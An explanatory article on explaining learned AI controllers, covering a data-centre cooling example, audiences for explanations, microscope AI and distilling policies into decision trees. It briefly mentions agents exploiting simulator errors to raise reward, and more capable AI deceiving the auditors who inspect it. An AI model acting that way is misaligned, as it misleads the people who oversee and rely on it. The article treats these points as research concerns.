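# Explaining learned AI controllers so that people can learn from them and check them

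## What is a learned controller, and what does it mean to explain one?

A control system steers a process, a vehicle or an agent by repeatedly taking measurements and choosing an action. For most of the history of engineering, a person wrote the rule that connects the measurements to the action. Thermostats and conventional autopilots have such rules, and an engineer who wonders why one of them acted can look up its rule. A learned controller gets its rule from training instead. Engineers specify what counts as good performance, let the system try actions in a simulator or on real equipment, and keep the rule that scores well, though often nobody can read it.

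Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to make such rules, or the actions they produce, understandable to people. Researchers hope this will let people learn from controllers that have found good strategies and catch those that have learned something wrong. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreed way of classifying them, partly because "explanation" covers several different things made for different people. Evidence that one kind of explanation works is poor evidence about the others.

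### How a controller learns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Suppose a controller trained this way runs the cooling plant in a data centre. Once an hour, it receives the outside temperature and the server load, which is how hard the computers are working as a percentage of their maximum. The controller then chooses one of three settings. Free cooling blows outside air through the building and costs little more than the electricity for the fans. The other two settings run either one or two chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. During training, energy use, overheating and wear on the chillers reduce the controller's reward.

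The two readings make up the *state*, the setting is the *action*, and the points (all negative here) are the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to every state. Some policies assign probabilities to the actions instead of picking one. Saulières sets out the standard mathematical description, the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. In the cooling example, the transition function would have to cover the weather and the habits of the data centre's customers. Nobody needs to write that function down, because the controller can learn from the hours it runs.

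The two readings are only part of the state. The warmth already in the server room and the number of chillers running also affect what happens next. Researchers call a partial view like this an observation. The cooling example ignores the difference between the state and an observation, but real controllers often have only an observation to act on.

Training aims to maximize the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The *value* Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

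Suppose it is eight in the morning, the chillers are off, the outside temperature is 18 °C and the load is 60 per cent. Both temperature and load usually rise after this hour. The hourly energy penalty is 1 point for free cooling, 4 for running one chiller and 7 for running two. Each chiller start adds 2 points for wear, and an hour of overheating adds 40. At nine the policy will run one chiller whatever happened at eight, but after an hour of free cooling the room will already be warm, with a one-in-four chance of overheating at nine. With γ at 0.9, and counting only these two hours, the values are as follows.

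| Action at eight | Reward at eight | Expected reward at nine | Q over two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free cooling | −1 | −16 | −15.4 |
| One chiller | −6 | −4 | −9.6 |
| Two chillers | −11 | −4 | −14.6 |

Free cooling is the most expensive choice over the whole morning, even though it is the cheapest for the hour. A technician who sees a chiller start on a cool morning might well think it a mistake, because the reason for starting it is something expected an hour later, which neither gauge shows.

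The controller does not begin with these numbers. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, it keeps an estimate of Q for each pair of state and action, and corrects the estimate after every trial:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one trial moves the estimate. Suppose the estimate for free cooling is −12, and the hour brings a reward of −1 and leads to a state whose best action has an estimated value of −16. This trial alone gives a value of −1 + 0.9 × (−16) = −15.4. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to −12.34. After enough trials, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

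Real projects have the same parts on a larger scale. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (Jagtap, 2026) describes controllers for the air flowing over wings and through engines. The state comes from pressure probes on a surface, the actions include jets of air and small movements of the surface, and a typical reward is the reduction in drag minus a penalty for the power used. In Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, engineers have trained an agent to manage air traffic in a simulation of London's en route airspace. The simulation draws on data from over 20 million flights, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*.

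### Why the weights do not show the rule

A controller as small as the one in the cooling example could store its values in a table. With temperature in whole degrees from −20 to 40 and load in whole percentages, the table would have about 18,000 entries. Reading it all would be tedious, but anyone could look up a row and see which action has the highest value. Tables become impractical as the number of sensors grows. Twenty sensors with ten levels each have more possible states than any computer could store.

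So engineers replace the table with a neural network, a long calculation that turns the readings into a value or a probability for each action. The network multiplies the readings by numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple curve or threshold, and repeats this layer by layer. Training adjusts the weights. A modest network for the cooling plant, with two inner layers of 64 units, has about 4,500 weights.

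An engineer can print every weight and, with patience, recompute any action by hand, but the printout contains no statements about cooling. No single weight stands for "16 degrees" or "busy afternoon". Each weight takes part in the calculation for a great many states, and its effect depends on the values of the others. Training doesn't push the weights towards an arrangement that a person could follow, because the reward depends only on how good the actions are.

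Opacity matters partly because a good score does not guarantee a good rule. Jagtap points out that when a consistent numerical error in a simulator raises the reward, the agent will learn to exploit the error, and the resulting strategy may be physically meaningless. An engineer could not tell from a list of weights that this had happened.

The policy in the cooling example depends on only two readings, temperature and load, so all of it fits on a chart with one reading on each axis. If each point is coloured by the action the network outputs, the policy appears as a few patches of colour. A policy that uses twenty sensors can't be charted this way. Even when a chart is possible, it shows which action goes with which readings, but not what the action is for.

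### What counts as an explanation

The most direct remedy is a *transparent policy*, whose whole decision rule a person can read. A transparent policy for the cooling plant might use free cooling below 16 °C, and otherwise run one chiller and add the second when the load passes 85 per cent. Decision trees, which arrange such tests in a branching diagram, are a common form, but a transparent policy can also be an equation or a short program. Because people read the same rule that runs the plant, the explanation cannot differ from what the controller does.

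A *post hoc explanation* leaves the opaque network in control and uses a separate method, after training, to explain what it does. For the eight o'clock decision, one explanation might be that the outside temperature counted for more than the load, and another that the controller would have chosen free cooling had the load been under 40 per cent. Both could be useful and both could be wrong, because the network did not use either to choose its action. How much this matters is in dispute. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) observes that much of the commentary, especially from cognitive science, accepts an explanation as useful if it matches the decisions, whether or not it is the one true account. That seems reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the next action. It is a weaker position for someone looking for faults, because an explanation can match every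 decision it has been checked against and still fail to match the network's decisions in new conditions, such as the first heatwave.

Researchers often train a readable policy to imitate an opaque network, a procedure known as distillation. The readable copy is a transparent policy if engineers install it in the plant as the controller. It is a post hoc explanation if they leave the network in control and use the copy only to understand it, in which case they must check how often the two agree.

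Control rooms also have *displays* of what a system is doing now. A panel for the cooling plant might show that one chiller is running, that the server room is at 24 °C, and that the controller expects to need the second chiller by two o'clock. Specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines, call this agent transparency, a confusing name because the network behind the panel may still be opaque. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, a paper about air traffic controllers (ATCOs), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) distinguish transparency, which covers what the system is doing and how it works, from explainability, which covers why it did one thing and not another.

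Transparency and explanation are easily confused in practice. A European project called ARTIMATION tested several screens for presenting an algorithm's solution to a conflict between aircraft. One showed only the solution, another added red and green zones for the bad and good alternatives, and a third added a timeline, a less efficient alternative and suggestions for acting later. The project described these as ways of presenting explanations. Fennedy and colleagues argue that they are better seen as levels of transparency, since each screen shows more than the last but doesn't necessarily help the viewer understand more. The criticism is fair, and it affects how to interpret any experiment in which the "explanation" is a more detailed screen.

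Explanations also differ in scope. A *global* explanation describes the whole policy, and a *local* one accounts for a single action. For a decision tree, the full tree is the global explanation, and the branch used to choose an action is the local one. Saulières adds an intermediate scope covering a particular sequence of actions and their results, such as one afternoon at the cooling plant. Scope is independent of method, so a post hoc summary of a network's usual behavior is global even though the network stays opaque.

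A readable policy also provides local explanations, because a reader can explain any single decision by following the branch that led to it. Working out the whole policy from local explanations is much harder. From a hundred correct explanations of decisions made on July nights, an engineer can learn very little about how the controller will behave in January.

### Who the explanation is for

An *operator* supervises the controller or works alongside it while it runs. At the cooling plant, this is the technician on shift, who sees the second chiller start at three in the afternoon and has a few minutes to accept or override the action. The technician needs a short explanation of that one action in that situation. An *auditor* examines what the controller has learned, either before it goes into service or after something has gone wrong, and may have weeks to do so. The auditor wants to know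 whether any combination of readings, including ones the plant has never encountered, would lead the controller to choose a bad action. Performance tests answer that only for the conditions they cover. *Explainable AI* (2026) urges certifiers to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", which means certifying a system on its explanations as well as its results.

The same person can change roles in a day. An air traffic controller who documents a decision afterwards, for example, is doing part of an auditor's job. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers about an imagined AI adviser. All eight wanted explanations to help them write a report afterwards, but they needed them less when the advice matched their own view. Eight interviews about a hypothetical system are only limited evidence.

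Aviation regulators formally distinguish the audiences for explanations. As Fennedy and colleagues report, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application arrives at its results, with suitable detail and at a suitable time. *Operational explainability* serves the end user, and *development explainability* serves designers and auditors. This wording predates the agency's newest text, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI (3 June 2026), which keeps the distinction. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to the opening chapters of that text, describes operational explainability as the right information at the right moment for the person using the system, and development explainability as the deeper technical view that engineers,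 certifiers and accident investigators need.

In Issue 02 (March 2024), EASA placed operational explainability under human factors and development explainability under assurance, the part of the framework that covers whether the developers built the system correctly. An applicant could do well on one kind of explainability and badly on the other.

Proposed Issue 03, a non-binding consultation draft, extends its coverage to learned controllers by adding reinforcement learning to the techniques covered (EASA, 2026). It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. When no user is present, nobody can read an explanation during operation, so the responsibility falls on whoever examined the controller beforehand.

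Learners are a third kind of reader and fit neither of the agency's categories. A trainee engineer, for example, may study the cooling controller to run a plant better without it. With learners included, the case for explaining controllers depends on three questions, each of which needs its own test: whether people learn from an explained controller and make better decisions once they no longer have it, whether operators perform better when the same controller comes with explanations, and whether auditors who can inspect a controller's reasoning find faults they would otherwise have missed.

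## Why might a readable controller teach people and be easier to check?

Two arguments favour making controllers readable, one about learning from them and one about checking them. They need different premises, and a controller can meet one set while failing the other. The argument about learning has three:

1. The controller has found something that people do not know.
2. Someone can put that knowledge into a form that people grasp.
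3. People who grasp it act better when the controller is not there.

The argument about checking has three of its own:

4. Tests cover only a few of the situations the controller could meet.
5. A readable rule covers all of them.
6. A person who reads the rule can recognise a bad one.

Technicians can learn from the cooling controller's habit of starting a chiller early only if they don't already do this themselves. Someone then has to put the habit into words they can use, such as "start one chiller at eight if it is already 18 °C outside and the load is 60 per cent". Knowing the rule must also help them run a plant better, which it might not do if the right threshold depends on twenty other readings.

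Tests usually can't cover every combination of sensor readings. Twenty sensors with ten levels each have 10²⁰ combinations, and a simulator that tried a million per second would need about three million years to test them all. Most combinations never occur, so engineers sample the likely ones, but they can still miss faults. If a controller goes wrong in one situation in 10,000, a thousand random tests will miss the fault about nine times in ten. Engineers would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Adding more tests won't reveal a fault that appears only in weather the tests leave out.

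Reading can be much quicker. A reader of the simple policy with free cooling below 16 °C can see that at 15 °C the plant relies on outside air alone, even when every server is at full load. Whether that is a fault depends on how much heat the fans can remove, which isn't in the rule, so the reader has to know the plant. The reader also needs the rule that runs the plant, not an imperfect copy.

### Microscope AI and the audit before use

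In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub) reported a version of both arguments. At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Much of the team's evidence came from networks that recognise images, so applying the arguments to controllers extends them beyond that evidence.

The first of Olah's four reasons for wanting to understand a trained network is auditing, in which developers examine what a system has learned before putting it into use. If they find that it is pursuing a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they discard it and train another. Hubinger adds that this requires a system that is not actively trying to deceive the people inspecting it. Deception is not a concern with a cooling controller, but it could be with much more capable AI.

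Olah's team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher has to work out what changed by inspecting the network, without looking at the pictures it gets wrong. An auditor who can win under that restriction can find faults that no test has yet triggered.

The last of the four was *microscope AI*. Developers would train a model to predict things, study it to find out what it had learned about the world, and leave people or some other process to act on those findings. Olah compared this with Google Translate. People use it for the translations, but the network must also contain a great deal of knowledge about languages, and a microscope would give people that knowledge directly.

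In the comments under the post, Olah confirmed the account and said that Nick Cammarata had coined the term and that the idea owed much to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen. When someone asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, Olah guessed that it must use concepts human players lack and hoped that people could understand them with effort, but called this "wild speculation". Olah also said that agents trained by reinforcement learning raise a much wider range of accident concerns than other models do. Learned controllers are agents of that kind, so Olah would not have chosen them first for use as microscopes. Still, another commenter noted that people can disconnect a trained agent from its equipment and study it, which is enough for the argument that people can learn from controllers.

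Dario Amodei restates the case for checking in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He runs the AI company Anthropic, which has invested heavily in interpretability research. He argues that developers cannot set firm limits on their models' errors because they cannot see inside those models, so businesses keep the models out of settings where a few mistakes could do great harm. He also writes that AI has become much better at predicting DNA and protein sequence data, but that biologists often get no insight from the patterns it finds. If that is right, a system can find patterns that people have missed and still teach them nothing until somebody translates those patterns into terms people understand.

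### What Google's operators learned

The argument about learning can be compared with a real case, the cooling of Google's data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018) describe it for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. In 2016 the two companies built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and applied by hand. By August 2018 a newer system was setting the equipment itself, under the operators' supervision. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system then chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that stayed within its safety constraints.

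When direct control began, the cooling plants used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than they had historically. Nine months later, they used around 30 per cent less. The company reported these figures itself, and they compare the plants with their own past rather than with similar plants running on ordinary rules at the same time.

The operators told the developers that they had learned some new best practices from the recommendation system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines instead of fewer. The direct controller also surprised them. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, said it learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which cut the energy needed for cooling.

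This is decent evidence that a controller can find things experienced people do not know, and that people can learn them. It does not show that people need explanations to do so. The operators saw which settings the system recommended and what happened when they used them. Gamble and Gao do not mention any explanation of why the networks favoured one action over another, either in the recommendations or later.

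An explanation might have added the reason, which is probably that the power a pump or fan draws rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Two pumps at half speed can therefore move as much water as one at full speed for about a quarter of the power (2 × ⅛). An operator who has only copied the habit may use it in a plant where it wastes energy, for instance because each extra machine uses a lot of power just by being on. An operator who knows the reason can work out when this will happen.

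DeepMind also didn't report whether the operators ran a plant better without the system. A case from an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California comes closer to answering that. The controller used *model predictive control*, in which engineers write a mathematical model of the building and software repeatedly uses it to plan the next day's heating and cooling. It isn't a learned controller in the usual sense, but the staff were in a similar position to Google's. Before the tests, the fans ran at nearly constant speed all year. Zanetti, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control*, report that the controller cut the energy used for heating, cooling and ventilation by about 40 per cent over 31 days in late 2020. Building on those tests, the facilities team wrote its own new rules, which followed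 the building's working hours and let the fans slow down when demand was low.

Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024) report in *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* that the laboratory's engineers got much of the predictive controller's savings this way, with far less complexity, but give no figure. In tests during 2023 and 2024, the predictive controller still used 45 per cent less energy than the improved rules, though over a different mix of seasons. Even so, the engineers learned something from the controller and used it without the controller. It is less clear what they needed to see to learn it, because they had both the test results and nearby colleagues who had built the controller and could answer questions.

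### Objections in principle

Some useful knowledge may not fit into human concepts. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a combative 2023 post, argues that studying the insides of networks has been mostly useless for discovering facts about the world, and that Go players learn from programs by watching them play. It compares studying a network's insides for this purpose to learning category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, by reverse-engineering a mathematician's brain.

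Olah was more hopeful, according to Hubinger. He thought that networks of middling ability are hard to read because they lack the capacity to form the right concepts and use muddled ones instead. Better networks should have clearer concepts, up to about human level, after which the concepts would be clear but alien. A complete translation might be as long as the Linux operating system kernel, which has millions of lines of code. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, was not persuaded, because a network may use simple concepts that are still hard to recover, just as neuroscientists struggle to recover ordinary human concepts from the brain's wiring.

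A rule's length hinders checking more than learning. The Berkeley staff left out most of what the predictive controller calculated, and their rules still saved energy. An auditor cannot do the same, because the fault may be in the part left out. A million-line rule covers every situation, as the argument about checking requires, but no one person will read all of it and find the faulty line.

Reading may also give people a false sense of understanding. The 2023 post's writer recalls spending five hours on one small mechanism in a language model and understanding much less of it than it had felt like. An auditor with the same false confidence might approve a controller that a colleague who knew less about it would have insisted on testing. A sensible safeguard is to make auditors prove their understanding by predicting what the controller will do or by finding planted faults, as in the auditing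 game.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* claims that people can probably get whatever they want from interpretability more easily without it. Google's cooling system fits this claim fairly well, because none of its eight safeguards required anyone to know why the AI chose an action. They included a filter that dropped actions the AI was not confident about, checks on each action against the operators' limits, an automatic return to a neutral state, and a human override. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes similar protection for a learned controller that runs the heating network of a research factory. The old rule-based controller takes over if the water in the middle of the buffer tank goes below 45 °C or above 85 °C during production.

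Safeguards like these catch only problems that someone thought to set a limit for. If the cooling controller had learned to respond to a faulty sensor by running the second chiller all night, no temperature alarm would sound. The electricity bill might reveal that something was wrong, but not which part of the policy to correct. Limits can also reduce savings, as they did when Google's developers deliberately confined their system to a narrow range of settings for safety. An auditor who understood the policy might be able to justify a wider range. The developers, however, planned to widen it "as the technology matures", which seems to rely more on the system's track record than on understanding its policy. The objection is weaker for small controllers, since a short decision tree takes little effort to read, and the 2023 post explicitly excludes small models from its criticism.

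The last objection, which is specific to microscope AI, is that a system people only study is worth less than one that acts. Olah mostly accepted this and thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. Google's operators had reached the same view from experience. Although they had been learning from their system, they told its developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could do the work itself and achieve similar savings.

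People can also study a controller that they run. They then lose the safety of never letting it act, but they keep whatever they learn. The knowledge is sometimes also easier to spread than the system. Zanetti and colleagues put the effort behind the first version of the Berkeley controller at 239 person-days, whereas the staff's own rules run on the building's existing management system. If a building cannot justify the full controller, a simplified rule taken from one may be the only benefit available.

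### Do operators switch off what they do not understand?

Researchers who work on buildings and industry often give a more practical reason for explanations: a controller saves nothing if operators turn it off. In *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) write, "An operator who does not trust a system will disable it." Facility managers are responsible for safety and comfort, and have to explain failures to tenants and regulators. The paper therefore treats explainability as a requirement for adoption.

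*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of AI for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, puts trust first among three barriers to adoption because operators cannot interpret or override black-box controllers. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of factory robotics, found that researchers repeatedly link adoption to transparency and operators' trust.

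The argument is plausible, but it rests more on experience and assertion than on data. Zech and colleagues draw on two projects in Austria, say that they claim no formal empirical method, and leave the validation of their advice to future work. They do not count how many operators switched a system off or compare controllers with and without explanations. They also say that flickering lights and temperature swings damage trust and often lead operators to disable a system, which could happen even when the operators understand the controller perfectly well.

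Lademann and colleagues suspect that explaining single actions will not be enough. Operators may reject even a controller that performs well if it runs the plant very differently from the way they know. This too is a judgement, not backed by figures from operators.

People with long experience of field trials see trust as a smaller factor. *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control?* (Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists four barriers: slow installation, dependence on highly trained specialists, fragile data systems, and a lack of skills and trust among the workforce. Henze and colleagues mainly blame the lack of a clearly demonstrated business case. They agree that one frustrated operator can end a project, but they trace some of the suspicion to earlier vendors who promised to "optimise" buildings and did not deliver. Well-measured savings might reduce that suspicion, but explaining the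 policy would not do much.

A fair test would install the same controller in similar buildings, add explanations in half of them, and log how often operators switch the controller off. A clear result would show only whether explanations keep controllers running. A false explanation can still reassure an operator, and switching the controller off is the right choice if it has learned something wrong.

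## How can a learned policy be turned into rules a person can read?

Researchers most often make a learned policy readable by expressing it as a decision tree. A small one for the cooling plant might be:

- Below 8 °C outside, use free cooling.
- At 8 °C or above, run one chiller if the load is under 60 per cent.
- At 8 °C or above, run two chillers if the load is 60 per cent or more.

Suppose it is 12 °C outside and the load is 70 per cent. The controller first tests whether the temperature is below 8 °C. It isn't, so the controller tests whether the load is under 60 per cent. It isn't, so the controller runs two chillers. Those two tests fully explain the decision because the rule uses nothing else.

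Each test is a node of the tree, each action at the end of a branch is a leaf, and the depth is the largest number of tests on any branch. This tree has three leaves and a depth of two. Some papers count the leaves as nodes too, which would give this tree five nodes. If the action is a quantity, such as a fan speed, a leaf can hold a number or a short formula.

The tree also makes a doubtful decision easy to find and change. In the earlier eight o'clock example (18 °C, 60 per cent load), one chiller was the best choice. This tree runs two, which scores 5 points worse over the two hours. An engineer could raise the load threshold to 65 per cent and know exactly which decisions had changed. They could not make such a contained correction by editing a network's weights.

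An engineer could write a tree this small by hand, but it is harder to produce one that contains what a controller learned in training. This can be done by copying a trained network into a tree or by training the tree itself.

### Copying a network into a tree

The simplest kind of distillation starts by running the network and recording each state and the action the network output. A standard program then fits a decision tree to the record. It tries every sensor reading and every threshold, keeps the test that best separates the actions, and repeats this on each side of the split until the tree reaches a size limit.

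A decision tree trained to copy a network from a record of its actions often fails, because the record covers only the situations that the network gets into. Suppose the network always starts a chiller before the server room warms up, but the tree makes a small copying error and starts it an hour late. The room is now warm, and the record has no example of what to do in a warm room. The tree's next action is little better than a guess, and it may lead to a situation even less like those in the record.

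A tree fitted only to a record of the network's own behavior can perform much worse than the network. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) copied a network that scored 1,000 at balancing a pole. A tree with 256 leaves, fitted to the network's own record, scored 155. A tree with 32 leaves, fitted to a record that also covered situations that trees get into, scored 777. On a simulated single-lane ring road, however, fitting a tree to the network's own record alone did just as well (123 against 122), perhaps because small errors there do not lead to traffic very different from usual.

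The method that produced the better tree is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Run the network and record the states and actions.
2. Fit a tree to the record.
3. Let the tree control the simulated plant, and record the states that result.
4. Feed those states to the network to see which actions it would have chosen.
5. Add these cases to the record, fit a new tree, and return to step 3.

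After the late start, the record would include the warm room and the network's action for it. The procedure relies on the network taking sensible actions in states it normally avoids, which is plausible if it made many mistakes of its own during training.

DAgger treats every disagreement as equally serious. In some states, though, any action will do, and in others a wrong one is ruinous. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, took this into account in an algorithm called VIPER, which gives each recorded state a weight:

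weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of the action the network chooses, normally the best available, and the lowest Q is the value of the worst action. A state with a best value of 10 and a worst of 9 gets a weight of 1, while a state with values of 10 and −40 gets a weight of 50. VIPER then draws cases from the record in proportion to their weights, so the second state appears 50 times as often in the data used to train the tree. A small tree has room for only a few tests, and the weighting concentrates them on states where a mistake would do a lot of harm. The eight o'clock state would get a weight of 5.8, the gap between −9.6 and −15.4.

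A state's weight depends on the worst possible mistake there, however unlikely. A state with two good actions and one disastrous one gets a large weight even if no tree would ever choose the disastrous action. Bastani and colleagues use the worst case because it never understates the harm from an error, which let them prove a limit on how much reward a copy can lose. The proof is for a more general algorithm, and decision trees do not meet its conditions, so for trees the weighting is a sensible heuristic without a guarantee.

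The weighting worked well on the video game Pong. The network played from the screen image, while the trees received a short list of readings such as the position and speed of the ball. VIPER needed 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score of 21, and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, they needed 127 and 3,459. The last point made VIPER's tree six times as large, so someone who wanted to understand the game might prefer the smaller tree.

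*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes a distilled tree in stages, so that a reader can follow how the structure changes and test each smaller version on the original task.

### Training the tree itself

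Copying a network into a tree requires a good network. Training a tree directly avoids this requirement, but the usual method of training networks doesn't work on a tree. That method changes each weight slightly in whichever direction raises the reward. Moving a tree's threshold from 8 °C to 8.1 °C has no effect unless the plant reaches a temperature in between, and then the action switches completely. The method therefore can't determine which direction to move the threshold to raise the reward.

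One solution is a soft tree, known in the field as a differentiable decision tree, which replaces each yes-or-no test with a proportion:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of readings, w holds a weight for each reading, b is the threshold and α sets how sharp the test is. If the test uses only temperature, with a weight of 1, a threshold of 8 °C and α at 1, then at 9 °C it gives 73 per cent to the warm branch and 27 per cent to the cold one. The output is a blend of all the leaves, so small changes to the numbers have small effects and ordinary training works. But the tree is no longer easy to read, because every test may combine all the readings and every leaf contributes to every action.

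Engineers can make the tree crisp after training by keeping only the most heavily weighted reading in each test, turning the proportions back into yes or no, and leaving one action in each leaf. The result is readable, but it is a different policy from the one that was trained. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this made little difference in balancing a pole, where the score went from 500 to 499.5. On Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the score fell from 98 to −88. In a simulation of drones tracking wildfires, the crisp tree scored slightly lower than the original tree but still did much better than a neural network (−36 against −87).

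Paleja and colleagues dealt with the mismatch in their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees. The crisp tree chooses the actions throughout training, so the tree being scored is the one people will read. The soft version is used only to calculate how to adjust the numbers. Each leaf holds formulas, such as one that sets engine thrust from height and falling speed. On a version of Lunar Lander with variable thrust, a tree with eight leaves and two readings per formula scored 258, against 299 for a network with 68,610 parameters. Formulas that used all eight readings closed the gap, but they leave a person much more to take in at each leaf.

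The biggest gain Paleja and colleagues report for a tree over networks is 33 per cent, on a simulated ring road with several lanes. The networks' score is an average of three, one of which had only 221 parameters and did badly. The tree scored only about 3 per cent higher than the best of the three (1,281 to 1,240). On a figure-of-eight road, a 16-leaf tree trained by imitation with DAgger scored higher than any of the directly trained trees or networks. These trees perform roughly as well as networks, which is enough to make them useful.

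The size of a decision tree trained by gradient descent has to be fixed before training. Hellouin de Menibus (2025), in the bachelor's thesis *SPLIT-PO*, added a switch to each test so that training could turn off unnecessary ones. The resulting trees had as few as one to three leaves and scored from 130 to 285 on Lunar Lander, against 287 for a neural network. More recent work simplifies the tests. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses standard reinforcement learning algorithms to train trees with one reading per test, so no performance is lost in a later conversion. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) pushes each test during training to rely mainly on a few readings, but does not force it to use only one.

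In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) train a decision tree policy without using soft trees. Their method, Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, it runs the current policy for 10,000 steps and works out which actions did better or worse than expected. It then raises the target probabilities of the better actions, lowers those of the worse ones, and fits a new tree to the targets from scratch. The new tree replaces the old one only if it improves the training objective. After up to 1,500 rounds, DTPO keeps only the most probable action in each leaf and returns the best tree it found.

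A DTPO decision tree with at most 16 leaves scored 494 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, while the better of two neural networks scored 493. A smaller tree for the same task has four branches. One moves the cart left when the pole is leaning left and turning further left, much as a person would move their hand to balance a broom, and another does the same to the right.

Vos and Verwer also show that a copied tree can inherit the failures of the network it copies. In a task where an agent crosses a three-dimensional grid full of hazards, the network that VIPER copied had learned nothing useful and scored 0, so VIPER's tree also scored 0. DTPO scored 49, close to the 53 of a network trained by a different method. On a large maze with slippery floors, the copied tree did better, scoring 0.62 to DTPO's 0.15. Neither approach is reliably better, so an engineer with enough resources should try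 both.

*In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) searches through the possible trees one by one instead of using learning. This is difficult because there are so many trees. With 20 thresholds for each of the cooling plant's two readings, there are 40² × 3³ = 43,200 possible trees of a given shape with two tests, and about 10¹⁵ with seven.

The search skips trees that would behave exactly like one it has already tried. Suppose a trial run with a threshold of 8 °C included no temperatures from 8 °C to 11 °C. Thresholds of 9, 10 and 11 °C would have produced the same run, so the search goes straight to 12 °C. For CartPole trees of depth two, this cut the number of trials from 2.2 million to 49,000 and the average time from 3.1 seconds to 0.2.

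The search guarantees the best tree of the allowed size, or proves that no such tree can perform the task. This guarantee applies only to the listed thresholds and starting states, and the simulator must always respond in the same way to the same inputs. The cooling plant would not meet this requirement unless its engineers accepted a fixed weather record. The search time grows exponentially with the number of tests.

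The table compares trees with the best network in each experiment. Scores in different rows are on different scales.

| Task | How the tree was made, and its size | Tree | Network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Copied with VIPER, 769 nodes | 21 | 21 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Half-cheetah, a running robot | Copied, 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Lunar Lander | Soft tree made crisp, at most 32 leaves | −88 | 88 | Silva and colleagues |
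| Lunar Lander, variable thrust | Crisp throughout, 8 leaves with formulas | 258 | 299 | Paleja and colleagues |
| CartPole | DTPO, at most 16 leaves | 494 | 493 | Vos and Verwer |
| CartPole, pole starts hanging down | Copied with VIPER, at most 16 leaves | 444 | 599 | Vos and Verwer |

Small decision trees can match neural networks on simple tasks, but these tasks are mostly games and standard benchmarks with few inputs. The results are of little help in estimating how large a tree a real plant would need.

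### From a network to a gearbox

In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) studied when an automatic car should change gear, a problem closer to industrial practice. Car makers usually store such rules in look-up tables, which list a gear for each range of readings. The international safety standard for vehicle software does not account for machine learning, so car makers cannot easily put a network in a car, even if it saves fuel, but they can use a table.

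The team, which included engineers from Bosch, trained networks in a simulator where a virtual driver follows a set speed over time. The networks received the car's speed, the engine speed and the position of the accelerator pedal, and chose a gear every half-second. The reward subtracted the fuel used and a penalty for straying from the set speed. The team then recorded each network's choice for every combination of 100 values of each input, a million states in all. These states cover the whole range of inputs, so the tree has no unfamiliar states to handle, but this method works only with very few inputs.

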